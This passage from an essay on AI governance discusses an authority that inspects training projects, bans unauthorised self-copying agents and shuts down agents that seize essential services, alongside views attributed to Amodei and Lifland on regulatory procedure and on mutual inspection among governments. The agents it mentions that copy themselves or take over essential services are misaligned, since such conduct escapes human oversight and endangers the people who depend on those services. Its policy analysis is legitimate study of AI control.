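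An authority could protect restrained agents without complete control. It could inspect large training projects, ban agents that copy themselves without permission, and shut down any agent that seized essential services, while leaving shops to compete as they liked. Amodei proposes letting the US government block dangerous models, but only through a defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power despite expecting many disputed judgments. Amodei also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, so that a weak national regulator would not have final authority.

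Several governments could share such powers and inspect one another, which would make it harder for any of them to become a tyrant. But like the developers, each government would keep the agreement only if the others could detect cheating often enough, and punish it heavily enough, for the expected penalty to exceed the gain from racing ahead.
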